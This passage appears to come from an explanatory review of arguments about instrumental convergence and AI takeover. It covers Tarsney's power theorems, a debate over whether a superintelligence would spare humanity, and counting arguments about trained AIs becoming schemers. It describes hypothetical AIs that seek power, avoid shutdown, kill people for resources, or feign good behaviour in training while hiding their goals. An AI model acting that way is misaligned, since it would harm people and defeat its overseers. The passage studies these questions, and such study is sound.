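Thorstad's most original objection is an example he calls the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' models with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move freely between these states, but it can never leave or affect anything outside. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

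In the earlier example, three of the four end states required Sia to stay on. If we replace the fourth, shutdown, with 97 Dreamland states, only three of the 100 end states are outside Dreamland. Sia then enters Dreamland with probability 97/100 and leaves people alone, though it doesn't value them.

Thorstad says that defenders of the theorems have two replies, and both create problems for them. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, but they would then be relying on a claim about what agents care about rather than on a count of states. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers could make a dangerous machine safe by telling it about Dreamland.

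Thorstad has some sympathy with the first reply, which seems the better of the two. An agent that wants paperclips would care little which sheep it was counting. But the reply also applies to the states outside Dreamland, since a paperclip maximizer wouldn't care about most of the differences between them either. To restore the original bias, a defender has to explain why the differences that matter to a random goal are mostly differences in the outside world. This amounts to assuming that goals are about how the world turns out, and the theorems needed the same assumption when the random goals were about whole histories.

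Thorstad's other complaints have less force against Sia than against predictions about machines that people build. He says that the theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, whose choices we most need to know about, but nobody designed Sia's goals. He also says that the theorems describe agents "wise enough" to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Under the orthogonality thesis, however, Sia could understand morality perfectly and not care about it.

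He makes a related point with an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts, most of the shuffled versions count against helping her. This gives us no reason to expect a moderately decent agent to harm her, but it would if we knew that the agent's values came from a random shuffle, as we have supposed Sia's do.

Sharadin (2024) was similarly sceptical, but for different reasons. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he argued that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. After considering the accounts philosophers have offered, he concluded that instrumental convergence gives us no reason to be scared.

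### Tarsney's four kinds of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to defend what he thought was right about instrumental convergence. He agreed with the critics that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof, because the existing theorems relied on overly strong assumptions about the agent's goals or its environment. His own framework applies to an expected utility maximizer in any finite decision tree. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome, such as 70% to A and 30% to B.

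Tarsney calls a utility function random if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetric:* the distribution stays the same when we relabel the outcomes.
- *Regular:* it doesn't rule out any kind of utility function in advance. More exactly, every region of the space of utility functions that has some volume also has some probability.
- *Non-uniform:* there is no chance that the agent gives every outcome the same utility, since such an agent would have no goals.

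He doesn't require the utilities to be independent, because ignorance of an agent's goals gives us no reason to assume they are. His results therefore hold for many distributions that Gallow's conditions exclude. But a symmetric distribution relates the utilities of every pair of outcomes in the same way, so it can't reflect the assumption that only similar outcomes have similar utilities.

Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He proposes four precise definitions of "wider", and for each he asks which of two positions an agent with a random utility function would choose.

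| Kind of power | A position gives more power than another if | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all the other position's lotteries and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | it offers all the other position's lotteries and lets the agent adjust each of them slightly in every direction | Always, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | it meets the inclusion condition after we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
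| Permuted interiority | it meets the interiority condition after we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

The proof for inclusion first shows that the stronger position can't be worse, because the agent can still choose anything the weaker one offers. Then, for any extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the weaker position, and by regularity these have nonzero probability. Suppose the weaker position offers A or B and the stronger one offers A, B or C. If there are no ties, C is the best option with probability 1/3. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between the positions and tosses a coin. Overall, it chooses the stronger position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

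In an example of interiority, the weaker position gives outcomes A, B and C a one in three chance each, and the stronger position lets the agent move a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others will move some probability from its least favourite to its favourite. It gains from the stronger position whatever its goals are, so it will accept at least a small risk to get there.

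Permuted inclusion gives a weaker result because extra options can be useless. In Tarsney's example, going up gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, which give A, B and C probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels A and B, the upper lottery matches the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But both lower lotteries shift probability from A to B, so the agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and these preferences are equally likely.

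Permuted interiority avoids this by letting the agent adjust its lottery in every direction. Suppose one position gives A, B and C fixed probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50% but lets the agent change these slightly. If the agent much prefers A to C, it still chooses the fixed lottery. If it likes them almost equally, it chooses the adjustable one because it can shift the probabilities toward the outcomes it prefers. Overall, it therefore chooses the adjustable position more than half the time.

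Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate the usual list of convergent goals. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent could probably get the same one by doing nothing, so survival gives more power by inclusion. Free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Resources such as money and energy may give more power by interiority, though Tarsney says this claim requires quite a bit of idealization.

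The dial example shows why claims about resources need this caution. Suppose Sia gives each final position of the dial a random utility from a symmetric distribution without ties. It can reach five positions with small moves alone and only four with the technology, so it improves its technology with probability 4/9. If it could still make small moves after improving its technology, it could reach 16 new positions, and the probability would rise to 16/21. The second version is probably more realistic, because technology usually adds to what people can do without taking away the old methods.

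Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions mainly because they describe outcomes differently. One position can include another only if the agent can reach the same outcome from both. This can't happen in Gallow's grand worlds, where the agent's path to an outcome is part of that outcome. Tarsney admits that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, in which case we could never be certain that it would do so. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the overall bias toward seeking power might remain.

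This seems right if Sia values paperclips about the same however it gets them, apart from a random like or dislike of the method. In Gallow's model, how much Sia values paperclips made one way is unrelated to how much it values them made another way. Tarsney's assumption is closer to what people normally mean by a goal, but not knowing Sia's goals isn't enough to justify it.

### Why there is no complete ranking by power

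Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so none of Tarsney's four relations may apply to them. It would help to have a single measure that ranked every position by power and told us which one a random agent would probably choose. Tarsney proves that no such ranking exists. The proof compares two positions. With ten outcomes, they are:

- *Veto:* the agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/9.
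- *Boost:* the agent raises one outcome's probability to 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please gives one randomly chosen outcome a utility of 0 and all the others 1. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0.

| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

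The easy agent prefers the veto because it has only one outcome to avoid, and the hard agent prefers the boost because it wants only one outcome. A regular distribution can't contain only one of these kinds of agent, but it can come as close to that as we like. So if a ranking puts the veto first, some regular distribution makes random agents almost certain to choose the boost, and the reverse is true if it puts the boost first. A ranking that treats them as equal also fails, because a distribution made up almost entirely of one kind of agent makes one choice much more likely than the other.

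Turner and colleagues could assign a number to every position only because their measure of power depends on a particular distribution over reward functions. Tarsney's theorem shows that this dependence is unavoidable. To predict what Sia would do when its options involve different kinds of power, we need to know something about how its goals arose, such as whether it is likely to be easy or hard to please.

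### Near-absolute power

The problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better, whether it is easy or hard to please. No agent is likely to have absolute power in practice, but one that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as well off.

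Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. They would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. Suppose an agent values its current prospects at 0.5, near-absolute power at 0.99 and a failed attempt at 0. It will try if its chance of success is higher than about 51%. If many agents have power and none can hope to dominate, the theory might be of little use in predicting what they would do.

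Sia is assumed to belong to the first group, so it is more predictable than most agents in one respect, because it would rarely give up that ability willingly. But Tarsney's theorems don't establish how it would use the ability. If its utility function comes from a symmetric distribution without ties, the chance that people do well is still M/N, the share of the outcomes it can reach in which they do.

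Tarsney also admits that one agent can gain power without another losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any of them could get any other topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He still expects power to involve at least some conflict when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, as Harris and Suo found in their mazes, but he leaves the formal question open.

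He thinks people can have reason to worry without knowing exact probabilities, and that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". He would find it more useful to know how often a random agent would seek power when it was likely to fail and failure would have serious consequences. Working that out would require a well-supported probability distribution over the agent's goals.

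## Whether a small positive value would spare humanity, 2023 to 2026

Suppose that Sia's goals give human welfare a small positive weight. The man with the frog pond cared a little about the frogs, but he drained the pond because it lay on the only ground that would bear a house. Sia wouldn't be that short of space. If it can reach a billion galaxies, it would give up only a tiny fraction of what it has by leaving one planet alone, so even slight concern for human welfare might lead it to spare humanity.

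### Soares and Christiano on the cost of sparing people

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 about an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and much of it restates the atoms argument. He adds that energy from living things could speed up the AI's first steps into space. An AI that leaves sooner can reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them too far away. People might also build a second superintelligence that could rival the first, and Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them forever.

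Soares answers the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows by saying that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something more useful to us. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having humans around wouldn't kill us either. But Soares thinks making a very capable AI care about us even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good goals.

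Yudkowsky said much the same in a question session for the Bankless podcast, published as *Transcript*. He agreed that an AI would need to care about us only "a very tiny fraction" to spare us, but said that getting a computer to run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time still requires writing all of Windows 11. The comparison also works for random goals under a simplicity prior, which favors shorter programs. A program that gives human welfare a weight of one millionth has to specify human welfare in full, so it is no shorter, and therefore no more likely, than a program that gives it a weight of 1.

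In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano said that Soares should have estimated how much an AI would lose by sparing humans. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing them, and that keeping the Earth livable might delay it by about a month. With losses that small, he argued, the outcome depends on whether the AI has even a tiny preference for or against human survival, which the essay had hardly discussed.

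Christiano thought an AI was quite likely to place a small value on human welfare. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expected minds to form preferences messily, and saw many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, not 99%.

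His examples are all of human preferences, so they are weak evidence of how often a random goal would include such a preference. A random weight on human welfare could also easily be negative. Christiano recognized that either sparing people or getting rid of them would take few resources, so a slight preference for one would be as decisive as a slight preference for the other.

Soares answered that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to build an optimized facsimile of humanity, which he didn't count as sparing us. People who decided to preserve nature might still change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals or changing the scenery to suit their taste. An AI with a stray fondness for humans might treat us the same way. He didn't claim to be confident that people would get nothing, and mentioned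 a spare asteroid or an alien zoo as possibilities.

### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answered people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Suppose that Sia builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. The Earth will freeze unless Sia leaves a gap for it. The Earth's radius r is about 6.4 million metres and its distance d from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share of sunlight that Sia would lose through the gap is

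πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−10)

Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman, is about $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he has $170 billion.

A commenter objected that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of objection in a follow-up, arguing that Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. If he spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are many more possible things than that.

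Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because people would be asking only to keep something they already have. Arnault might care about that difference, since he presumably has some sympathy for people who stand to lose their homes. An agent without such sympathy would have no reason to treat lighting the Earth differently from any other use of the same sunlight.

The Solar System is so large that the gain g from clearing people away is small compared with everything else Sia has. But under the earlier condition, g > c + v, a small gain is enough if v is zero and c is smaller than g. So Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent agent has no reason to spare people just because it would give up little by doing so. He limits his argument to indifferent agents, and several commenters complained that he hadn't answered Christiano, whose argument was about agents that care a little.

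The size of the Solar System wouldn't matter much to an agent that did care about humans, either, because human bodies use so little energy. Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion of them, at about 100 watts each, use 800 billion watts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though growing food would take much more.

### Linear and logarithmic returns

Whether a small weight on human welfare is enough to spare humanity depends on how Sia's utility grows as it devotes more resources to a feature of the world. Suppose Sia divides a fixed budget of resources among many features, including human welfare. Let w_i be the weight on feature i and x_i the share of the budget it gets, so the shares add up to 1.

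Suppose first that value is linear in resources, which means that each extra unit is worth as much as the last:

U = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Sia then spends the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, because moving resources there from any other feature raises the total. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in 2025 by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, similarly says that if he valued peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he would just eat peaches rather than devote 1% of his pantry to apples.

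If we draw Sia's weights for 1,000 features independently from the same continuous distribution, human welfare has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the largest weight. For the same reason, people had a 1 in 100 chance of keeping land that had 100 possible uses. If another feature gets the largest weight, Sia devotes no resources to people, even if it values their welfare. Similarly, in the Bit Universe, Sia burned a region it valued because it valued another region more.

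Now suppose that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the resources adds the same amount of value:

U = w_1 log x_1 + w_2 log x_2 + … + w_n log x_n

Assume that all the weights are positive and add up to 1. The best plan follows in three steps:

1. A little more of the budget is worth w_i / x_i per unit if Sia spends it on feature i.
2. If this number were higher for one feature than for another, Sia could do better by moving resources to the first.
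3. Under the best plan it is therefore the same for every feature. Since the weights and the shares both add up to 1, x_i = w_i.

Each feature gets a share equal to its weight. If the budget is the Sun's output and human welfare has a weight of one millionth, people get a millionth of that output, about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Under linear returns, people would get nothing even if human welfare had a weight of 0.999 and another feature had a weight of 1. The shape of the utility function therefore matters more here than whether the weight on human welfare is zero.

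However, the logarithm is a favorable assumption for human welfare. It falls without limit as x approaches zero, so Sia always gives some resources to anything with a positive weight. Returns can diminish more slowly. If value grows with the square root of resources, for example, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its weight. The table compares the three cases when human welfare has a weight of one millionth and a single other feature has the rest.

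| How value grows with resources | Share spent on human welfare | Compared with the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | 0 | Nothing |
| As the square root | About one trillionth | About 1/450 |
| As the logarithm | One millionth | About 2,200 times |

The square-root agent would set aside nearly 500 times the energy that human bodies run on. That isn't enough to light the Earth, but people might survive in some kind of shelter.

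Even with logarithmic utility, Sia can spend nothing on human welfare if returns start to diminish too late. Suppose we replace log x with log(x + a) for both features, where a is a small constant. The share that Sia spends on human welfare is then about w − a if the weight w is larger than a, and zero otherwise. For example, Sia spends nothing on human welfare if w is one millionth and a is one hundred-thousandth.

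A goal could also mix these shapes. Yudkowsky suggests that if an AI's utility function had a hundred pieces, the AI could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better by using more energy, which would be enough to make it want the whole Sun. It could still devote some of the Sun to a different piece of its utility function. Suppose Sia values paperclips linearly, at 1 for each star it uses to make them, and values human welfare at w log x, where x is the number of stars it devotes to people. It gives people more until the marginal value of doing so, w / x, falls to 1, so they get w stars. If w is one millionth, they again get 2,200 times the Earth's sunlight, whether Sia has one star or a hundred billion.

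None of the distributions over utility functions described so far was designed to estimate how often returns would diminish. Returns were linear by assumption in the one with bell-curve weights. A simplicity prior might make diminishing returns fairly common, since writing "log" in front of a term takes only a few extra bits. But Yudkowsky expects goals without built-in limits to be simpler than goals with them, and nobody has worked out what proportion of goals would have diminishing returns.

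### Delay, interference and heat

Sparing people would take more than sunlight. A commenter on the sunlight essay imagines an AI that would pay $1 for a person's survival, in an economy that is quickly taking the Earth apart. In that economy, air, food and a safe place to live would be complicated, expensive products, and $1 wouldn't cover them.

Delay is probably the largest loss an AI would take by sparing humanity. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A billionth of those resources is far more than the similar-sounding sunlight figure, which is a share of one star's output. If Sia can reach a billion galaxies with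 a hundred billion stars each, a billionth of the total is an entire galaxy.

One of Greenblatt's readers describes an agent for which this difference matters. The agent counts each killing of a living human as a loss of 1, and gains 1,000 from each star it uses for its own purposes but only 10 from each star it gives to people. Killing eight billion people would therefore be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The reader concludes that the agent would give up a small part of the universe to avoid killing anyone, but would give people nothing beyond what they needed. This conclusion holds if sparing people means losing fewer than eight million stars. If the agent lost a galaxy by waiting in order to spare them, that loss would be 12,500 times as large as the loss from killing everyone.

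One commenter objected that one galaxy is still enormous even if it is a billionth of the total. Greenblatt replied that he meant an agent that spends a fixed fraction of its resources on people however rich it becomes, as an agent with logarithmic returns on everything would. He added that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This shows that a capable mind can have such preferences, but not that they are common. Another commenter thought it "absolutely bonkers" to expect them in a superintelligence, since ignoring scale in general would cripple many of its abilities. Greenblatt answered that a superintelligence might plausibly have preferences that aren't linear in resources, or that aren't only about the final arrangement of matter.

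We can check how much delay the logarithmic Sia would accept. Losing a small fraction δ of everything it has would cost it about δ in utility. We can't set people's share to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so suppose that neglect would leave them with a thousandth of what they would otherwise have. With a weight of one millionth, saving them from this is worth

10^(−6) × log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10^(−6)

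or about seven millionths, using natural logarithms. If a delay costs a billionth of everything, Sia could afford it thousands of times over. But this assumes that Sia is patient. If it discounts the future by just 1% a year, which is mild by human standards, a month's delay costs it about 0.08% of the value of everything it does afterwards. That is more than a hundred times what saving people is worth to it. Greenblatt also lists impatience among the main reasons why a small amount of care might not be enough.

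The risk that people would interfere can outweigh a small liking for them in the same way. If people had a one in a thousand chance of building a rival that took half of Sia's resources, the expected loss would be about a hundred times what saving them was worth. Christiano considered this risk important for weak AIs, which might kill people because they couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. He thought a very powerful AI could reduce the danger to almost nothing using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that even several superintelligent guards for every person would use little compared with a trillionth of everything. Sia is very powerful by assumption, so once it is in control, the risk of interference should add little to the resources needed to spare people.

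Christiano also thought industry on Earth was a more likely threat to people than a Dyson sphere. A gap in the shell wouldn't help them if Sia's factories overheated the planet. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. An industry as large as today's would produce more waste heat than that after doubling 13 times. If the waste heat equaled the absorbed sunlight, the Earth would have to give off twice as much heat as it does now, which would raise its absolute temperature by about a fifth. If the atmosphere trapped heat as it does today, the average surface temperature would rise from roughly 15°C to roughly 70°C.

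Sia could avoid this by doing most of its building in space, which Greenblatt thinks would delay it by less than three years and probably by less than one. Or it could expand on Earth until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while people moved in, then continue. He thinks this would probably take less than a month. Scanning people's brains and running their minds on computers might use even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the total. An agent that cares only slightly has a reason to choose the option that satisfies it with the fewest resources, and people might not consider life in a shelter or on a computer to be doing well.

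### What the small weight is for

Suppose that Sia does set aside a millionth of the Sun's output for something to do with people. Diminishing returns increase the size of that budget, but Sia will still spend it on whatever most increases the feature it values. A commenter on the sunlight essay imagines an AI that, other things equal, prefers a world with one more happy human, but only because it values one particular computation in the human brain. It therefore covers the world with chips that imitate that part of the brain.

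In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind this worry and behind Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile under extreme optimization. The closest he has seen to a formal argument is "extremal Goodhart", a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone tries to maximize it. Two utility functions may agree closely about the outcomes a weak agent can reach, but that agreement may break down over the far larger range that a strong agent searches. The outcome that one function ranks highest may then rank no better under the other than an outcome picked at random.

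A man who likes the sound of a healthy pond will look after his frogs if that is the only way to hear it. If he can buy a very good loudspeaker, he may stop looking after them. He still likes the sound as much as ever, but he no longer needs healthy frogs to hear it.

Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notices that it applies to humans as well as machines. People who want to maximize happiness and people who want only to minimize suffering agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Two people with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness could diverge in the same way. If tiny differences in values are always fatal, then almost anyone given unlimited power would produce a future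 as bad as a paperclip maximizer's by everyone else's standards.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people with such power would produce far better outcomes than a world of paperclips, partly because they wouldn't kill everyone. One possible explanation is that people's selfish or local wants are eventually satisfied, leaving room for wider concerns. He asks whether the same could be true of an AI's values. The calculation with logarithmic returns suggests that this would help if Sia valued several things, including human welfare, but would help much less if Sia valued only a distorted version of human welfare.

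Another answer to Soares's worry about facsimiles is that the small preference might be to leave existing people alone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs that learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans, but it would avoid harming those who already exist. Greenblatt finds a similar kind of care plausible, in which an agent respects what existing intelligent beings actually want. He concedes that an agent that cares only about how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favour people just because they were using it first.

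A preference of this kind would protect people better than a fondness for something human, because the people themselves would decide what satisfied it. But one of Greenblatt's critics called it a very narrow target among possible minds, and said that anyone who could expect an AI to hit it would have solved 90% of the problem of giving AIs good goals. Greenblatt replied that humans have this preference to some extent even though the target is narrow. But humans evolved among others whose wishes they had to take into account, and we know of no similar reason for Sia to have it. To include this preference, a random goal would also have to be about how Sia behaves along the way, not just how the world ends up.

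### Greenblatt's estimates

Sia could have reasons to spare people even if it placed no final value on them, and these reasons raise the cost c in the condition g > c + v. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in something like today's society would probably doom itself too, presumably because it would still need people to keep its machines running. Sia could outgrow that need. It could also trade with people, but Yudkowsky points out that people would have to produce more with the Earth's sunlight than Sia could, which is unlikely. Trade with others is more promising. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and Greenblatt adds acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. A commenter on the sunlight essay suggests that sparing people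 would take few resources and would show other superintelligences that Sia doesn't betray those who helped it. Another replies that those superintelligences might think of humans as a kind of rock, and so wouldn't see killing them as a betrayal. Even a willing buyer might prefer stored copies or a zoo to people who live as they like.

Greenblatt combines these considerations into rough estimates of what would happen if AIs with goals their developers didn't intend took over the world. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone would pay them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, for example because of impatience or a race between rival AIs. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of around 70% that the motivation exists and is enough. He then adjusts for a 30%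 chance that the motivation is large (more than a thousandth of the AIs' concern) and for the chance that they don't want to expand quickly.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance that it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | Not given, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

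Overall, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all living people to die. If an AI drastically changes someone without their consent, he counts that as death, so a facsimile of the kind Soares described wouldn't count as survival. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and he doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anyone does.

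The notes led to a long discussion, and Levin was still responding to them in 2026 in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*. During that discussion, Greenblatt became a little less optimistic. He saw about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He thought it about 75% likely that trade would give them a reason to spend that much, if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered them more for something else. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people to perhaps 35%.

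The reader with the example about stars was much more pessimistic and put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 or 15%. That included about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had built safe AIs, and 5 to 10% for dealings with aliens. The reader thought dealings with aliens would help only if the aliens cared about humans in particular and wouldn't accept a trillion happy beings elsewhere instead.

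These estimates are for AIs that people train, and training is one of Greenblatt's reasons for thinking they might care about people. That reason doesn't apply to Sia, whose goals have no known connection with people. His argument from trade applies more easily to a random goal, since Sia could keep people alive as part of a trade without valuing their survival. But the other party would have to care about people and be able to supply something Sia wants.

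## Whether real AI systems have random goals, 2024 to 2026

To build an AI system, developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. They set the weights at random, so at first the network produces little but noise. They then repeatedly show it examples, measure how far its outputs fall short, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the outputs, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The random draw is therefore of initial weights, not of a utility function, and training changes the network so much that we may learn little from those weights about the finished system's goals.

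### Counting the goals that fit

A counting argument infers that a result is likely because there are many ways for it to happen. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a forum post from May 2026, gives a typical example: unless training strongly favours the few goals compatible with our survival, the AI will probably end up with some other goal. This is the small-target argument applied to trained AI systems, where the premise that nothing favours human welfare becomes a claim about what training favours.

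Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* makes a related argument about schemers, machines that behave well during training only because good behaviour will help them pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to score well, whereas an honest machine needs a fairly specific one. Carlsmith wrote that there are therefore "more" schemers than honest machines and that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. He put more trust in a vaguer version of the argument, that there seem to be many ways to get a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously.

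A schemer would be more like Sia than any other machine people might train. If almost any goal would produce the same good behaviour, we can learn almost nothing about the goal from that behaviour.

Belrose and Pope (2024) answered with a parody of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Training mostly produces networks that learn the pattern in their examples. By the parody's reasoning, it should produce networks that memorize the examples instead, because there are more ways to memorize. A network that memorizes can do anything on new cases, while one that learns the pattern has to compute something specific.

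One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If training covers 992 pairs, the number of ways to answer every possible question while getting those 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of these give nonsense for the other pairs, yet the trained network learns to add.

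Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, although the bad networks were close by in the space of possible weights.

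Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which Keynes's book-cover example and Bertrand's chord paradox had already cast doubt on. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The parody succeeds against anyone who counts functions and treats them as equally likely. It doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%, because a schemer would also do well on new examples, so a good score on them is evidence only against memorizing. Belrose and Pope's more relevant argument is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. This is a reason to think scheming is harder to learn than honesty, but they present the argument only briefly.

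### Weighing the goals instead

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. There are many more goals of the form "the goal is" plus a random word than goals of helpfulness. Equivalently, an instruction that leaves the goal to whatever is in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Byrnes thought this kind of count doesn't predict memorizing. Another commenter explained that this is because a simple function corresponds to more settings of the weights than a complicated one.

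On this view, the number of rival goals matters only in combination with how strongly training favours each of them. If p(G) measures how strongly training favours goal G before we look at the examples, then the chance of getting G is

p(G) / Σ p(G′)

where the sum is over every goal G′ that fits the examples, including G. Suppose training favours the intended goal a million times as strongly as any one rival. With 1,000 rivals, the intended goal has a 99.9% chance. With a billion rivals, it has a 0.1% chance. We need both numbers, and nobody has measured either of them for a superintelligence.

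One defender of counting arguments argued that, on any reasonable weighting, the unwanted goals would still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. A critic asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image recognition, or assistants that follow instructions in languages their instruction training didn't cover. The critic also described an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

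This experiment is good evidence that training can produce the wrong goal and that correcting it can take little data. But the researchers could correct the goal because the agent's behavior revealed it when they moved the coin. Byrnes thought a capable schemer wouldn't reveal its goal, since giving the right answers would best serve whatever goal it had. He conceded that such a schemer is far beyond game-playing agents and may not be a good description of current language models either.

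Similarly, a commenter on the 2026 post argued that of all the weight settings that would make a gigantic network superintelligent, only a vanishingly small fraction would make it friendly. Making friendliness likely would therefore take a lot of very specific information about which weights to favour. The post's author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. Perhaps some process would produce machines that spare people just as reliably.

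Training on human text and human approval supplies much specific information about people, so the comparison with legs is fair. But legs evolved because they helped animals survive where they lived, and training can likewise favour concern for people only so far as that concern affects the scores. If a machine could score equally well by wanting approval, or by pretending to care, training narrows the range of goals without picking out human welfare. The commenter who imagined the gigantic network gave made-up odds of friendliness, which were tiny for a random network and perhaps 50% after all the stages of training, and agreed that almost all the work is in figuring out what training does.

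### A machine that paints barns

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. *IABIED Book Review*, a forum review from January 2026, quotes this as the book's central claim. The book's argument that such a machine would have strange goals doesn't require the goals to be random.

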